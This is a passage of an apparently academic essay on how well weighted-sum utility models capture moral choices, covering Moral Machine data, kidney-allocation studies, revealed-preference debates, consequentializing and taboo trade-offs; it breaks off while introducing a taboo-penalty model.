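The fullest attempt to find out what a simple model of moral choice leaves unexplained is by Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*. They took 15,226,477 Moral Machine decisions in which an empty car must hit one of two groups of pedestrians, and fitted three logit models. The "utilitarian" model has one weight for each of the 20 character types and adds up the weights of everyone in a group. The "deontological" model ignores who the characters are and has two penalties, one if saving the group requires the car to swerve and one if the group is crossing illegally. The hybrid model combines them:

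V(group) = Σ uᵢnᵢ + Σ λₘfₘ

Here nᵢ is the number of characters of type i and uᵢ is the weight on that type. The term fₘ is 1 if principle m applies to the group and 0 otherwise, and λₘ is the weight on that principle.

To estimate how much was predictable, they trained a neural network with more than 3,000 parameters on the same information. Unlike the hybrid model, the network could weigh a girl on the left differently from a girl on the right. All the models learned from about 80% of the dilemmas and made predictions for the rest.

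| Model | Accuracy | AIC per decision |
|---|---|---|
| Deontological | 63.0% | 1.303 |
| Utilitarian | 71.9% | 1.161 |
| Hybrid | 75.6% | 1.052 |
| Hybrid after four rounds of additions | 76.8% | 0.999 |
| Neural network | 76.8% | 0.999 |

The original hybrid model is 96% complete if a coin toss is the naive rule and the network is the best available prediction. The best possible prediction may be more accurate than the network's. A lookup table reached 80.4%, but Agrawal and colleagues scored it on the same answers it was built from, so that figure is too high.

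The Akaike information criterion (AIC) is a standard way of deciding whether a more complex model is worth having. It equals twice the number of parameters minus twice the log-likelihood, and lower is better. The network easily beat the hybrid model on AIC, despite having over 3,000 parameters to the hybrid's 22, because the dataset is so large. As the number of decisions grows, so does the total gain from better predictions, while the penalty for extra parameters stays fixed. Across 12 million decisions, an average improvement of 0.00025 in log-likelihood per decision is enough to offset the penalty for 3,000 extra parameters, so AIC at this scale is little more than a measure of fit.

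Agrawal and colleagues wanted the hybrid model to predict as well as the network while staying readable. The usual method is to examine the model's largest errors, but here many of those were noise. In the worst case, 99.4% of 649 respondents apparently chose to kill four people to save a dog and three cats, while the hybrid model predicted 11.5%. In 44 similar dilemmas, between 11.3% and 25.5% of respondents chose to kill the humans, so the model's prediction was probably right despite the odd result. The researchers therefore looked for dilemmas in which the hybrid model's predictions differed from the network's.

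Many of these cases involve a choice between saving people and saving animals. *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (2019), an earlier version of the work, describes a car heading for a pregnant woman who is crossing illegally, while a cat crosses legally in the other lane. About 78% of respondents chose to save the woman. The simple model predicted 41%, because its penalties for swerving and for illegal crossing together outweighed the difference in value it assigned to a woman and a cat. The network predicted 80%.

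The first round of additions gave the model a separate term for humans versus animals and five more for differences in age, sex, fitness, status and number. The second round split some of these terms and added others, including terms for doctors or pregnant women versus other people and a special case for criminals versus animals. The third and fourth rounds let the terms vary with the traffic signal and the car's direction. By the end, the model had about 210 weights.

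The researchers then tested three of the patterns they had noticed in preregistered experiments with about 2,000 new participants.

- **Criminals and dogs.** Participants were less willing to save a criminal instead of a dog than to save other people instead of a dog. In one version, 65% saved the criminal and 89% an ordinary man. All 18 comparisons of this kind were statistically significant.
- **Children crossing illegally.** A weighted sum predicts that adding the same adult to both sides changes nothing. In the Moral Machine data, respondents saved a girl crossing illegally over an old woman 66% of the time, but only 53% when a woman accompanied each of them, as if the adult should have known better. In the experiment, three of the four expected differences were significant, and seven of the eight comparisons expected to show no difference showed none. The percentages in the paper's supplement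 run in the opposite direction from its text, possibly because two columns are mislabelled, so this is the least secure of the three results.
- **Missing traffic signals.** With no signal to show who was crossing legally, participants treated a man in the car's path almost as if he were breaking the law, but gave a woman more benefit of the doubt. The same happened with large and athletic people. All eight predictions held.

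These results give simple models considerable support. A weighted sum with 22 weights came within 1.2 percentage points of the accuracy of a network with more than 3,000 parameters, and it predicted better than the network when samples were small. Because the researchers could read the model, they could see why it failed and use the failures to make predictions about new participants. Those predictions could have been wrong, so they provide the kind of test that Roberts and Pashler ask for. They are more persuasive than the match in accuracy.

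The match is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers stopped adding terms when the two models' scores were as close as possible, so the match is partly a result of their stopping rule. Both models also pool all respondents and use no information about who is answering, so they could agree perfectly about the average respondent and still describe no individual. The network doesn't have to add up a fixed value for each character to make its predictions, so equal accuracy can't settle whether people add up such values. Agrawal and colleagues assumed throughout that people compare total values, and they acknowledge that this assumption may be wrong.

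Good fit does not settle the weights any more than it settles the process. The researchers also used a standard statistical method to build a second model, starting with over 1,500 combinations of features and discarding those whose weights might be zero. It predicted 75.8% of decisions correctly, one percentage point less than the final hybrid model. Its weights are 0.692 for a man and 0.152 for a dog, so a man counts for about four and a half dogs. In the final hybrid model the weights are 0.339 and 0.333, so anyone who took them as measures of moral worth would conclude that a man and a dog matter almost equally. That model also favours the man, but almost entirely through a separate term for humans over animals.

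## Different ways of deciding that fit equally well

Psychologists faced the same difficulty long before anyone fitted utilities to moral dilemmas. In the 1950s, some used weighted sums to describe the judgments of clinicians, who seldom believed they were simply adding things up. Hoffman (1960), in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, argued that even a formula that predicted all of a clinician's judgments would not reveal how the clinician reached them. Formulas that look different can always give the same answer. For example, when scores X and Y are positive, X + Y equals the square root of X² + Y² + 2XY, so no set of judgments could show which formula a clinician was computing.

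Hoffman took the word "paramorphic" from mineralogy. Calcite and aragonite are both calcium carbonate, with the same chemical formula but different crystal structures. A weighted sum describes a judge the way a chemical formula describes a crystal. The description is accurate and useful for prediction, but incomplete, because different ways of deciding could fit the same weighted sum.

In one of Hoffman's examples, a counselling psychologist called D rated people's sociability from eight personality scores. In an interview, D described looking for an overall pattern in which some scores mattered mainly at the extremes and others worked in pairs. Hoffman turned this description into a formula with products and curves and fitted its weights to D's ratings. The formula's predictions correlated with the ratings at 0.88, slightly below the 0.91 for a plain weighted sum.

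Hoffman suggested that people may like to think of themselves as more complex than they are. But the formula may also have poorly captured what D said. *Nonlinear models of clinical judgment* makes a similar point about a much-studied set of diagnoses collected by the psychologist Paul Meehl. It argues that earlier attempts to find non-linear judgment in these data failed because they lacked good non-linear models. Models that accounted for the scatter in each patient's scores fitted better than the weighted sum.

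### Why weighted sums are good imitators

Dawes explains in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) that weighted sums do well when each attribute affects the choice in the same direction whatever the values of the others, as when more years of life always count in a patient's favour. Nearly any sensible way of combining such attributes will rank the options much as a weighted sum would. In one experiment he describes, researchers set the value of each ellipse as size times eccentricity, plus eccentricity times greyness, plus size times greyness, so the effect of size depended entirely on the other two attributes. An equally weighted sum of the three attributes still had a correlation of 0.97 with the true values.

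The choice of weights often matters little too. If X and Y are uncorrelated and equally spread out, X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.80, although the ratio between the weights differs by a factor of four. Dawes also compared ways of predicting the grades of psychology students at Illinois. Weights fitted to the judges' predictions gave an average correlation of 0.50 with the actual grades. Random weights with the correct signs gave 0.51, and equal weights gave 0.60.

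Kidney choices can show the same effect. Suppose patients have 0, 1 or 2 dependents and would gain 10, 20 or 30 years of life, which makes nine possible patients and 36 pairs. One respondent always picks the patient with more dependents and uses years only to break ties. A weighted sum reproduces all 36 of her choices whether it counts each dependent as 25 years or as 40. Both versions imply that enough extra years would outweigh a dependent, but she would pick the patient with more dependents however many years the other patient would gain.

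A second respondent treats having dependents as worth 15 years, however many dependents a patient has. He is indifferent in three of the 36 pairs. A weighted sum that counts each dependent as 7.5 years agrees with him in 31 of the other 33. That weight is the average of the 15 years he gives the first dependent and the zero he gives the second, so it is too low for the first and too high for the second.

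### Twenty people explain their choices

These respondents are invented, but people do describe rules like theirs. In 2024, Keswani and colleagues interviewed 20 members of the American public about who should get a kidney. Participants imagined helping a hospital committee write its rules and discussed which attributes should count. They then chose between the patients in each of three pairs and explained why. Two of the pairs came from an earlier study in which people often changed their answers to repeated questions, so the interviews show how people handle difficult cases.

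Ten participants used thresholds or transformed an attribute in some other non-linear way. Three considered only whether a patient had dependents, not how many. One of them said the suffering was enormous whether one child or two lost a parent. Four counted time on the waiting list only once it reached five to ten years, because the interviewers had told them this was the average life expectancy on dialysis.

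Participants also ignored some information. Most dismissed the number of hours a patient could work after the transplant, and seven set aside small differences in attributes they considered relevant. Two said that dependents mattered only if the dependents, or the patient, were young. A single weight on dependents can't represent this, because their importance changes with the rest of the description.

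When the choice was hard, eight participants decided by one prominent attribute, though not all by the same one. In the third pair, one participant used the years to be gained and another used the time on the waiting list, and they chose different patients. Four others gave each patient points for favourable attributes, which is much closer to a weighted sum.

Some participants were still working out what they thought. Six expressed uncertainty about their decisions, and four changed their minds about whether an attribute was relevant. One of these four had ruled out work hours and then used them as a sign of the patient's quality of life. A model with fixed weights would treat such changes as noise, even when the person had found a reason for them.

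The interviews also contain evidence for weighted sums. Keswani and colleagues showed participants five descriptions of ways to decide, including going with one's gut and choosing the option one would regret least. Most gave their highest ratings to if-then rules and to weighing the attributes, and many picked weighing as the best match. They could say which attributes weighed more but not by how much. The researchers suspect that participants often described the policy they would recommend instead of how they had decided.

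That is a general problem with asking people how they decide, and Hoffman's psychologist D is a reason to take it seriously. Someone who has to give reasons may also think more carefully than someone clicking through a survey. The interviews show which processes researchers should consider, but researchers still need to test whether models of those processes explain people's choices better.

### A model built from people's rules

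Cousins, Keswani and colleagues built such a model in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*. It has two stages. The person first edits each attribute separately, for instance by ignoring it, reducing it to "any or none", or giving less credit for each additional year. A fixed rule then combines the edited attributes into a choice. The researchers derive this structure from five axioms:

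- **Complementarity:** the order in which the two patients appear makes no difference.
- **Weak transitivity:** the probability of choosing A over C follows from the probabilities for A over B and B over C.
- **Codomain span:** for any patient and any probability between 0 and 1, there is another patient against whom the first would be chosen with that probability. This is a technical condition.
- **Noninteractive compositionality:** the effect of changing two attributes together follows from the effects of changing each one alone.
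- **Conditionally interactive compositionality:** this is a looser version of the previous axiom. It lets certain attributes affect how the person edits the others, as when years of life count only for patients without dependents.

The first three axioms imply that each patient has a score, and that the choice probability is an S-shaped function of the difference between the scores. The fourth makes the score a sum of separately edited attributes. If editing only multiplies each attribute by a constant, and the curve is logistic, the result is the ordinary kidney model. The two-stage model is therefore still a utility model, one that allows more kinds of editing but assumes that people add up the results.

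The paper also proves that assuming people compare scores rules out very little without further restrictions. If the possible patients can be listed, any rule for choosing between two of them that ignores the order in which they are presented can be written as a function of the difference between their scores. The proof gives the patients scores of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. No two pairs have the same difference, so the function can assign to each difference whatever the person would choose for that pair.

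Cousins and colleagues tested the model on kidney choices from the ten-day experiment described earlier. Removing repeated questions and inattentive sessions left about 383 answers from each of 15 people in Study One and about 330 from each of 40 people in Study Two. They also simulated five decision-makers with known rules, each making 1,000 choices. They trained a separate model for each person on 70% of that person's answers and used it to predict the rest. The table gives average accuracy for the main models.

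| Model | Study One | Study Two | Simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage model | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Logistic regression | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Drift diffusion (evidence builds up until the person decides) | 0.89 | 0.88 | not run |
| Small neural network | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Decision tree (if-then rules) | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| "Bradley–Terry" | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.77 |

On the real choices, the two-stage model and logistic regression have the same accuracy in Study One and differ by one percentage point in Study Two, where the standard deviations are about five points. Ranking models by accuracy can also favour the wrong process. None of the five simulated decision-makers computes a weighted sum of the raw attributes, but logistic regression still predicts 85% of their choices. It does better than the decision tree, although two of the five follow explicit chains of if-then rules.

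The last row of the table looks odd because logistic regression on the differences between two patients' attributes is itself a Bradley–Terry model. According to the appendix, the model labelled "Bradley–Terry" calculates each patient's score with a two-layer neural network, while the logistic regression uses a weighted sum. The 11-point gap in Study Two is therefore not evidence against the Bradley–Terry formula. The network may have fitted noise in the roughly 230 answers it was trained on, or the software may not have found good settings for it.

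Accuracy can give little sign that a model has missed the rule behind the choices, as the simulated decision-maker DM1 shows. DM1 gives one point to the patient who would gain more years of life, one to each patient with any dependents and one to each patient who has waited more than six years. The simulation then adds a random term to the difference in points. A patient with a one-point lead gets the kidney 84% of the time, and chance settles ties, so even someone who knew the rule could not predict every choice. The fitted two-stage model clearly shows the jump from no dependents to one and the jump after six years of waiting, while logistic regression fits a straight line through both. Their accuracy is nonetheless similar, with the two-stage model predicting 76% of DM1's choices and logistic regression 74%.

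The gap between the two models is larger, at four points, across all five simulated decision-makers. The other four have no random term and toss a coin only when patients are tied, so noise obscures less of the error when a model gets their rules wrong. The real questions may also have concealed some differences, because most attributes had only three possible values, which makes a threshold hard to detect.

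With real people, there is no known rule to check a model against. One participant in Study One, P4, seems to treat dependents almost as a yes-or-no question and to consider years of life only when a patient has no dependents. The two-stage model that suggests this was right 78% of the time, compared with 76% for logistic regression. With standard deviations of four or five points, the two-point difference is weak evidence. Nobody asked P4 about the rule, but it is plausible because people in the interviews described similar ones.

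### Choices that go in a circle

Some rules make predictions that no utility model can match. Suppose someone counts how many attributes favour each patient and picks the one with the higher count. Three patients are enough to send this person round in a circle:

| Patient | Years gained | Dependents | Years waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 20 | 0 | 4 |
| C | 10 | 2 | 2 |

Suppose A beats B on years gained and dependents, B beats C on years gained and waiting time, and C beats A on dependents and waiting time. A rule that picks whichever option is better on more attributes would choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. The rule is easy to follow and treats every attribute sensibly, so it is a plausible rival to the Bradley–Terry model. A researcher who included these three pairs could learn more about the decision process than from hundreds of random ones.

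The two-stage model cannot produce circular preferences either, because weak transitivity rules them out. One of the five simulated decision-makers, DM5, counts attributes in exactly this way, and is the only one for whom Cousins and colleagues report no advantage for the two-stage model over the simpler models. They acknowledge that real people sometimes violate their axioms, which they say describe how a person would ideally decide. They ask whether an AI system should copy that ideal or what people actually do.

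### Quantum models and taboos

*Quantum choice models* (Hancock, Broekaert and colleagues, 2020) compared the logit model with one built on quite different mathematics. It used data from *Taboo trade-off aversion* (Chorus, Pudāne and colleagues, 2018), in which 99 people each accepted or rejected 16 transport policies. Each policy raised or lowered car tax by €300, daily travel time by 20 minutes, serious injuries by 100 and deaths by 5.

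The quantum model uses probability rules from physics. It represents a person's state of mind as an arrow of length one, with one axis for accepting the policy and another for rejecting it. The probability of each answer is the squared length of the arrow's projection onto that answer's axis, and by Pythagoras's theorem the two probabilities add up to one. Thinking about the ethics of a policy can rotate the arrow and so change the probabilities. The model does not add a random term to a utility.

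In their basic versions, with five parameters each, the logit model had a log-likelihood of −721.2 and the quantum model −725.4. Both have a pseudo R-squared of 0.34. Their weights are also similar, with the change in deaths counting 0.81 times as much as the change in tax in the logit model and 0.79 times as much in the quantum model. A more elaborate quantum model, which treats the moral attributes differently from tax and time, reached −712.9 with two more parameters. On the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises extra parameters more heavily than the AIC, this model did slightly better than the basic logit model, at 1,477 against 1,479. Hancock and colleagues conclude that the quantum approach can capture and explain moral choices. It can describe these choices, but such a small difference in fit is little reason to believe that people decide by the process in the quantum model.

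Models that fit about equally well can also give different weights. Chorus and colleagues had proposed a logit model with a penalty for taboo trade-offs, which here means accepting more deaths or injuries to save money or time. Adding the penalty to the basic logit model improved the log-likelihood by less than two points, to −719.5, but lowered the weight on deaths from 0.81 to 0.66 times the weight on tax. The basic model has no separate term for people's reluctance to make such trades, so its weights on deaths and injuries reflect some of that reluctance.

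The effect can be much larger. *Taboo trade-off aversion in choice behaviors* (Smeele, van Cranenburgh and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments in the Netherlands, on health insurance and on organ transplantation policy. In one, the ordinary model's estimate of how much people would pay to save an additional patient's life was about 3.5 times the estimate from the model with a taboo penalty. A government that used these estimates to decide which medicines to fund could reach very different decisions depending on which model it relied on.

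### When the process matters

Hoffman thought that models of judgment had to predict and to lead to further testable predictions, but did not have to resemble anything in the judge's mind. This is reasonable for many purposes. Cousins and colleagues accept that accurate prediction may be enough for an online recommender system. The same goes for breaking ties in a kidney exchange, since different processes could produce the same ranking of patients.

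They think the process matters more in medicine and criminal sentencing, where people expect reasons for a decision. There is also no correct answer about who should get a kidney, so people have to judge a model partly by how it decides. One participant in interviews by Keswani and colleagues worried that AI systems "don't think like a human" and might rank priorities differently. The respondent who cares only whether a patient has dependents would have a similar complaint if a hospital told him that each dependent counted as 7.5 years. The model's choices would usually match his, but he would reject the reason for them.

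Not everyone wants a machine to copy how they decide. Some participants hoped an AI would be more objective than they were, because they thought their own experiences, such as being parents, had biased them. Researchers have also not yet shown that people understand or trust the two-stage models more than simpler ones. Cousins and colleagues say testing this requires studies with users.

The decision process also matters for prediction when the cases change. Smeele, Chorus and colleagues (2023), in *Towards machine learning for moral choice analysis in health economics*, warn that standard choice models are likely to mislead policymakers because they include only some features of moral decision-making. The respondent with the threshold shows how this could happen. Suppose the hospital must choose between a patient with four dependents who would gain 10 years and a patient with one dependent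 who would gain 30. The weighted sum that matched 31 of his 33 choices counts each dependent as 7.5 years, so it scores the first patient 40 and the second 37.5 and predicts that he would pick the first. He would actually pick the second, because both patients have dependents and the second would gain 20 more years.

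## What a utility weight says about a moral reason

The respondent who cares only whether a patient has any dependents would reject the 7.5 years that the model assigns to each dependent. Whether his objection matters depends on whether a utility is meant to summarize his choices or to measure how much he cares. The figure summarizes his choices fairly well, since it reproduced 31 of 33, but it is wrong as a measure of how much he cares about a second or third dependent. Economists and philosophers have argued over these two readings for decades, mostly with examples about goods like apples and coffee, and their arguments bear directly on the value claim.

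### A summary of choices or a state of mind

Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, call the first reading behaviourism and the second mentalism. To a behaviourist, "she prefers patient A to patient B" means that she chooses A, or would if asked. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defended a radical version called "mindless economics" in 2008. They hold that choices are the only evidence economists should use, and that two theories that imply the same choices are one theory. On that view, there is nothing to find out about which of Hoffman's two equivalent formulas a clinician was computing.

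Dietrich and List reply that "revealed preference" conflates the idea that choices are economists' only evidence with the idea that choices are all economists may believe in. The first does not imply the second. Archaeologists dig up pots and pans, but their theories are about how people lived. Economists' best theories of choice all contain something that plays the role of a preference, and scientists normally accept that the things in their best theories exist, as physicists do with electrons. Dietrich and List conclude that economists should provisionally treat preferences as real mental states.

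This is a better argument for preferences in general than for any particular weight, because it applies only to what the best theories require, and models with quite different weights often predict moral choices about equally well.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman makes mentalism more specific. His 2012 book *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare* treats a preference as a person's ranking of alternatives in light of everything she considers relevant, a view he defends in *Subjective total comparative evaluations* (Hausman 2024). He denies that preferences can simply be choices, because choices also depend on beliefs. Suppose a doctor would rather give the kidney to A but picks B because she wrongly believes that A has left the waiting list. Anyone who equates preference with choice has to say that she prefers B.

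Thoma accepts part of this in *In defence of revealed preference theory* (2020). Economists must describe the options as the chooser sees them, so the doctor was not choosing between A and B. Thoma thinks economists can concede this and still treat preference as choice. She argues for treating it that way in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory* (2021). People choose out of habit, impulse, obligation or calculation, and a model that doesn't specify the cause can cover all of these choices, as well as those of pigeons.

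Thoma answers the usual complaint that such a model explains nothing by arguing that mentalist preferences explain less than they appear to. She imagines drinking coffee one morning and tea the next. To find a consistent preference here, an economist has to describe the options in detail, for example as tea on the day of an important meeting, when the tea is decent, the flat is not about to run out of it, and so on. But she chose tea for a much simpler reason, which is that she wanted to stay calm that day, even though she likes the taste of coffee. She probably has no attitude to the fully described options.

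Fitting a utility model with a weight on dependents does not by itself show that people hold one of these simpler attitudes, though the weight looks like one. Thoma's *Reply to Hausman* (2023) separates two steps. Economists first find patterns in choices, such as which aspects of an option make people more likely to pick it, and then ask which mental states best explain the patterns. Fitting the model is the first step, and claiming that people value what the weight measures is part of the second.

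Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, argues that fitting a choice into a wider pattern is a way of explaining it, while Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, thinks the recent defences fail. However this dispute is settled, the value claim needs further evidence. If Thoma is right, a weight describes a pattern in choices, and the pattern alone doesn't show what people care about. There is a real ranking behind the choices if Hausman is right, but it includes whims and unexamined habits as well as moral convictions.

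### One ranking, several motives

The economist Amartya Sen made a related criticism of his own profession in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973), using the prisoner's dilemma. Each of two prisoners gets a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, but both get shorter sentences if both stay silent than if both confess. Suppose they stay silent out of a code of honour. Someone who infers preferences from choices will conclude that each prefers silence, yet each may still want the shorter sentence he would get by confessing and be acting against that wish.

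According to *The Utility-Maximizing Model of Rationality*, Sen also argued that calling a preference "revealed" presupposes an inner state for behaviour to reveal. The behaviour may reveal that state, or it may serve some hidden purpose. For example, a survey respondent who wants to seem kind may pick the patient she thinks a kind person would pick.

*Rational Fools* (Sen, 1977) distinguished narrow self-interest, sympathy and commitment as motives (Peter and Schmid, 2005, *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment*). If news of torture makes you miserable and you act to stop it, you act from sympathy, and you gain if you succeed. If the news does not make you feel worse off, but you think torture is wrong and act to stop it, you act from commitment. Economists had been using a single ranking to represent a person's interests, welfare, idea of what should be done and actual choices, and Sen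 asked, "Can one preference ordering do all these things?"

Three people might each put a weight of 0.50 on dependents. The first has children and would benefit from a policy that favours parents. The second finds the thought of orphans unbearable. The third has no children and feels no particular distress, but believes that society owes something to people who care for others. The value claim is clearly true of the third person, arguable for the second and false of the first.

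Hausman thinks Sen was wrong to introduce several concepts of preference. He would keep one total ranking and treat interest and duty as influences on it. This sensibly simplifies a theory of what people will buy, but it widens the gap in the value claim, because a total ranking by definition does not separate moral reasons from other reasons.

### A rule as one more weight

A good fit between someone's choices and a utility function also doesn't show that the person judges actions by their consequences, though the word "utility" encourages this mistake. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019), in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, note that the Moral Machine study by Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues introduces its utility functions with a reference to Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism. But Bentham used "utility" to mean happiness, which he thought people ought to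 maximize, whereas a fitted utility is whatever number best predicts the choices.

A rule against intervening can easily become part of a utility weight. Suppose a respondent gives each life a weight of 1 and has a penalty of 2.5 for making the car swerve. She will swerve if doing so kills one person and saves five, because the net gain of four lives exceeds 2.5, but not if it kills one and saves three. The hybrid model of Agrawal and colleagues contains a penalty of this kind. These two numbers could describe a consequentialist who counts a killing by intervention as an especially bad outcome. They could also describe someone who believes that such killings are wrong even when they do more good than harm, except when a great many lives are at stake.

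Philosophers call this kind of rewriting "consequentializing". In *What Matters and How it Matters*, Dietrich and List (2017) count a moral theory as consequentializable if someone can rank all the options so that, in every situation, the acts the theory permits are exactly the highest-ranked ones available. Jamie Dreier and Douglas Portmore suggest that every plausible theory passes this test if "consequences" is defined broadly enough to include, for example, the fact that I have killed someone by swerving. Campbell Brown argues that some theories fail the test.

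Dreier and Portmore differ over what a successful rewriting shows. Dreier thinks the choice between two theories matters little if they permit the same acts. Portmore thinks that such theories can still differ on what makes those acts right, and that moral theories exist to answer that question. Someone who only wants to predict choices can side with Dreier. The value claim is about what people consider important, so it needs an answer to Portmore's question.

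Dietrich and List propose a format that keeps the reasons. It has two parts: a list of the properties that matter in a given situation, and a relation that specifies which sets of properties outweigh which others. Write K for the situation and N(x, K) for the properties of option x that matter in it. Then x is permissible if, for every available option y,

N(x, K) ⊵ N(y, K)

where ⊵ means "outweighs or ties with". For a utilitarian, the only property that matters is total welfare, and more outweighs less. For a theory that Robert Nozick called a "utilitarianism of rights", the properties are violations of rights, and fewer outweigh more. The two theories may recommend the same act, but their lists show that they do so for different reasons.

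A stricter theory of rights permits only acts that violate no rights, so it implies that every available act is wrong when each one violates someone's rights. No utility function can represent this verdict, because one of two options always has the higher utility unless they tie. A survey that makes people choose can't record it either. A Moral Machine visitor who thinks that both outcomes are impermissible has to click on one of them or leave the website.

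### What else is on offer

Some theories are hard to rewrite this way because whether an option is right can depend on the alternatives. In an example from Sen, a dinner guest who likes large apples is offered a large, a medium and a small one. He takes the medium one because taking the largest would be rude. Without the large apple, the medium one is the largest, so he takes the small one. His behaviour is sensible, but no single ranking of the three apples can produce both choices. Sen (1993) concludes in *Internal Consistency of Choice* that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without looking beyond them to the chooser's aims, values or norms.

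A researcher who offered the guest only pairs of apples would never notice the problem. The guest would take the medium apple over the large one, and the small one over either of the others. A utility function that ranks small apples first and large ones last fits all three choices perfectly. The researcher would report that the guest likes small apples, when in fact he likes large ones, and would wrongly predict that he takes the small one when offered all three.

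Choices between pairs of options can also reveal other theories of this kind. Dietrich and List discuss satisficing utilitarianism, which permits any option with at least 80% of the total welfare of every alternative. If three options are worth 100, 85 and 70, the theory permits either option when the choice is between 100 and 85, since 85 is more than 80, and either when it is between 85 and 70, since 80% of 85 is 68. Between 100 and 70, it permits only 100. A follower of this theory who tosses a coin whenever both options are permissible will split evenly on the first two pairs and always choose 100 over 70. A Bradley–Terry model that matches the first two pairs must give all three options the same utility, so it predicts an even split between 100 and 70.

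Defenders of consequentializing can reply that these examples describe the options in too little detail. "The medium apple when a larger one is available" and "the medium apple when it is the largest" are different options, and the guest can rank one above the other, so a ranking can still fit the guest's choices. But if each description includes the whole situation, no option appears in two situations, and some ranking will fit any set of verdicts. Dietrich and List rightly regard such a ranking as a cumbersome list of the verdicts. They acknowledge that their own format has a similar weakness, because it can also represent any set of verdicts if any logically possible property may count as a reason. Either approach is informative only if something other than the choices limits what may count as an option or a reason.

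Experiments with money show that real people also respond to which other options are available. *Mathematical foundations of moral preferences* (Capraro and Perc, 2021) reviews several. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum, and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Responders were more likely to accept a split of 8 for the proposer and 2 for themselves when the proposer's only alternative was to keep all 10 than when it was to split the money evenly. Accepting or rejecting leads to the same payoffs in both cases, so no utility function of the payoffs alone can explain the difference. In the dictator game, where one player decides how much to give the other, some people gave when they could only give or keep, but kept everything when they could also take money.

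Capraro and Perc attribute these results to people's preference for following their own norms about what is right, and they review models that add norms to the utility function. In these models, a norm is one more weight, like the penalty for swerving. One advantage is that researchers can ask people separately what they think is right and test whether the answers predict behaviour, so the evidence for the norm doesn't come only from the choices the model is meant to explain.

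### One answer, several concerns

Psychologists have faced the same problem with sacrificial dilemmas, which ask whether it is acceptable to kill one person to save several. Researchers used to call a yes answer "utilitarian". In 2015, Guy Kahane and colleagues tested whether people who say yes also show the impartial concern for everyone's welfare that defines utilitarianism.

In these four studies, people who endorsed sacrificing one person to save others mostly did not show more impartial concern for people's welfare. Those who endorsed more sacrifices were more tolerant of clear wrongdoing in business and scored higher on a measure of psychopathic traits. They also agreed more with rational egoism, gave less of their money to charity and identified less with humanity as a whole. In the last two studies, endorsing sacrifice was not associated with typical utilitarian views about helping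 distant strangers or making sacrifices oneself. These correlations across groups do not show why any one person endorsed a sacrifice. Some surely did so out of concern for the people who would otherwise die. Others may just have been less troubled by killing someone. A model fitted to their answers would give both groups a high weight on the number of lives saved.

Paul Conway and Bertram Gawronski had tried to separate such concerns in 2013 with a method called process dissociation. They added dilemmas in which the harm does too little good to be worthwhile, so that a concern for outcomes and a rule against harm both favour refusing. Let U be the probability that outcomes drive the answer, and D the probability that the rule does when outcomes do not. Then:

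refusals when the harm is not worthwhile = U + (1 − U) × D

refusals when the harm saves more people = (1 − U) × D

Subtracting the second line from the first gives U, and D follows. Suppose two respondents both refuse in 60% of the standard dilemmas, where the harm saves more people. They get the same score on the usual measure. The first refuses in 70% of the other dilemmas, which gives a U of 0.10 and a D of 0.67. The second refuses in 95% of them, which gives a U of 0.35 and a D of 0.92. She cares more than the first about both outcomes and the rule, but the two concerns offset each other in the standard dilemmas.

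Refusing to harm someone usually also means doing nothing, so D may include a plain reluctance to act. The CNI model, introduced by Gawronski and colleagues in 2017, has a separate parameter for this reluctance. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues, 2025) describes the model's three parameters as sensitivity to consequences (C), sensitivity to moral norms (N) and a preference for inaction (I). Consequences decide the answer with probability C. If they don't, norms decide it with probability N. If neither does, the person does nothing with probability I. The questionnaire includes dilemmas in which the norm forbids action and others in which it requires action, such as a rescue.

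For example, two hypothetical respondents could both have a C of 0.2. The first has an N of 0.75 and an I of 0.5. The second ignores norms, so her N is zero, but her I is 0.875. Both act 30% of the time in the standard dilemma, where a norm forbids an act that would do more good than harm. But when a norm requires an act that would do more harm than good, the first acts 70% of the time and the second only 10%.

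Jonathan Baron and Geoffrey Goodwin criticized the CNI model in 2020. They argued that it should not count reluctance to cause harm by acting separately, because that reluctance is part of what makes people give rule-based answers. They also found that many respondents did not accept the researchers' assumptions about which outcome was worse or what the norm required. Someone who doubts that a harmful act would save the others may refuse because of its consequences, but the model will attribute her refusal to norms or a preference for inaction. Baron and Goodwin rewrote the dilemmas to reduce this problem, but it remained substantial. The model's parameters were meant to separate people's reasons, but they are estimated from choices, so different reasons can still produce the same estimates.

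Even so, the method can reveal differences that a single score does not. People tend to approve of more sacrifices after discussing them in groups, and an earlier study with the CNI model attributed this to greater sensitivity to consequences. Keshmirian and colleagues had copies of the same language model discuss dilemmas in pairs and threes. All six language models also became more accepting of sacrifice, but their shift was associated with weaker sensitivity to norms or greater impartiality, depending on the model. The researchers add that these patterns describe the models' answers, not how the models work internally.

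### Putting a price on a refusal

Some people don't weigh certain goods against each other at all. They think it is wrong even to consider accepting deaths in return for money. Chorus and colleagues tried to capture this in the study of transport policies described in the previous section. They added a penalty to the usual weighted sum:

V(policy) = Σ βₖxₖ − τT

Here xₖ is the change in attribute k, such as car tax or deaths, and βₖ is that attribute's weight. T is 1 if the policy involves a taboo trade-off, such as more deaths in return for lower tax, and 0 otherwise, and τ is the size of the penalty.

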